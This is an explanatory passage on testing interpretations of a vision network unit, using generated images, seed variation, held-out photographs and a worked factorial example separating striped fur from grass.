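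Repeating the generation with different seeds takes little compute, but agreement between the results can be misleading. If a generator adds grass to 90% of its tiger pictures, five independent pictures will all contain grass 59% of the time, whether or not the unit responds to grass. More seeds would eventually produce a tiger without grass, and if that picture activates the unit just as strongly, the grass was probably irrelevant. A second generator is most useful if it was trained on different images, because it may not share the first one's tendency to add grass.

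Next, the researcher generates images at several ordinary activation levels, such as those that 15%, 5% and 1% of photographs exceed. Each image needs its own round-trip check, because a generator may miss the intended level. If the images show bold stripes at the highest level and car grilles at lower ones, one image is not enough to represent the unit. If faint stripes already produce a high activation, the unit is more like the second unit in the earlier table than the first.

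Only the last check tests whether the generated image leads to correct predictions about real images. The researcher writes down what the generated image seems to show, then uses that description to predict how strongly the unit responds to photographs that weren't used to make the image. These should include a random sample of photographs that activate the unit strongly. If the description is "striped fur" and 40 out of 100 of those photographs show none, the generated image has left something out. The test should also include photographs that activate the unit moderately, for which people's predictions were much worse.

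Other photographs should separate things that usually occur together. Suppose that the average activations are 8 for striped fur in grass, 7.5 for striped fur without grass, 0.5 for grass without striped fur, and 0.3 for neither. Striped fur then raises the activation by

(8 + 7.5)/2 − (0.5 + 0.3)/2 = 7.35,

while grass raises it by (8 + 0.5)/2 − (7.5 + 0.3)/2 = 0.35. Grass is nearly irrelevant, even if it appeared in every generated image. But if most of the striped animals were tigers, a unit for orange fur could produce the same four averages. Greyscale copies of the same photographs would show whether the colour matters.
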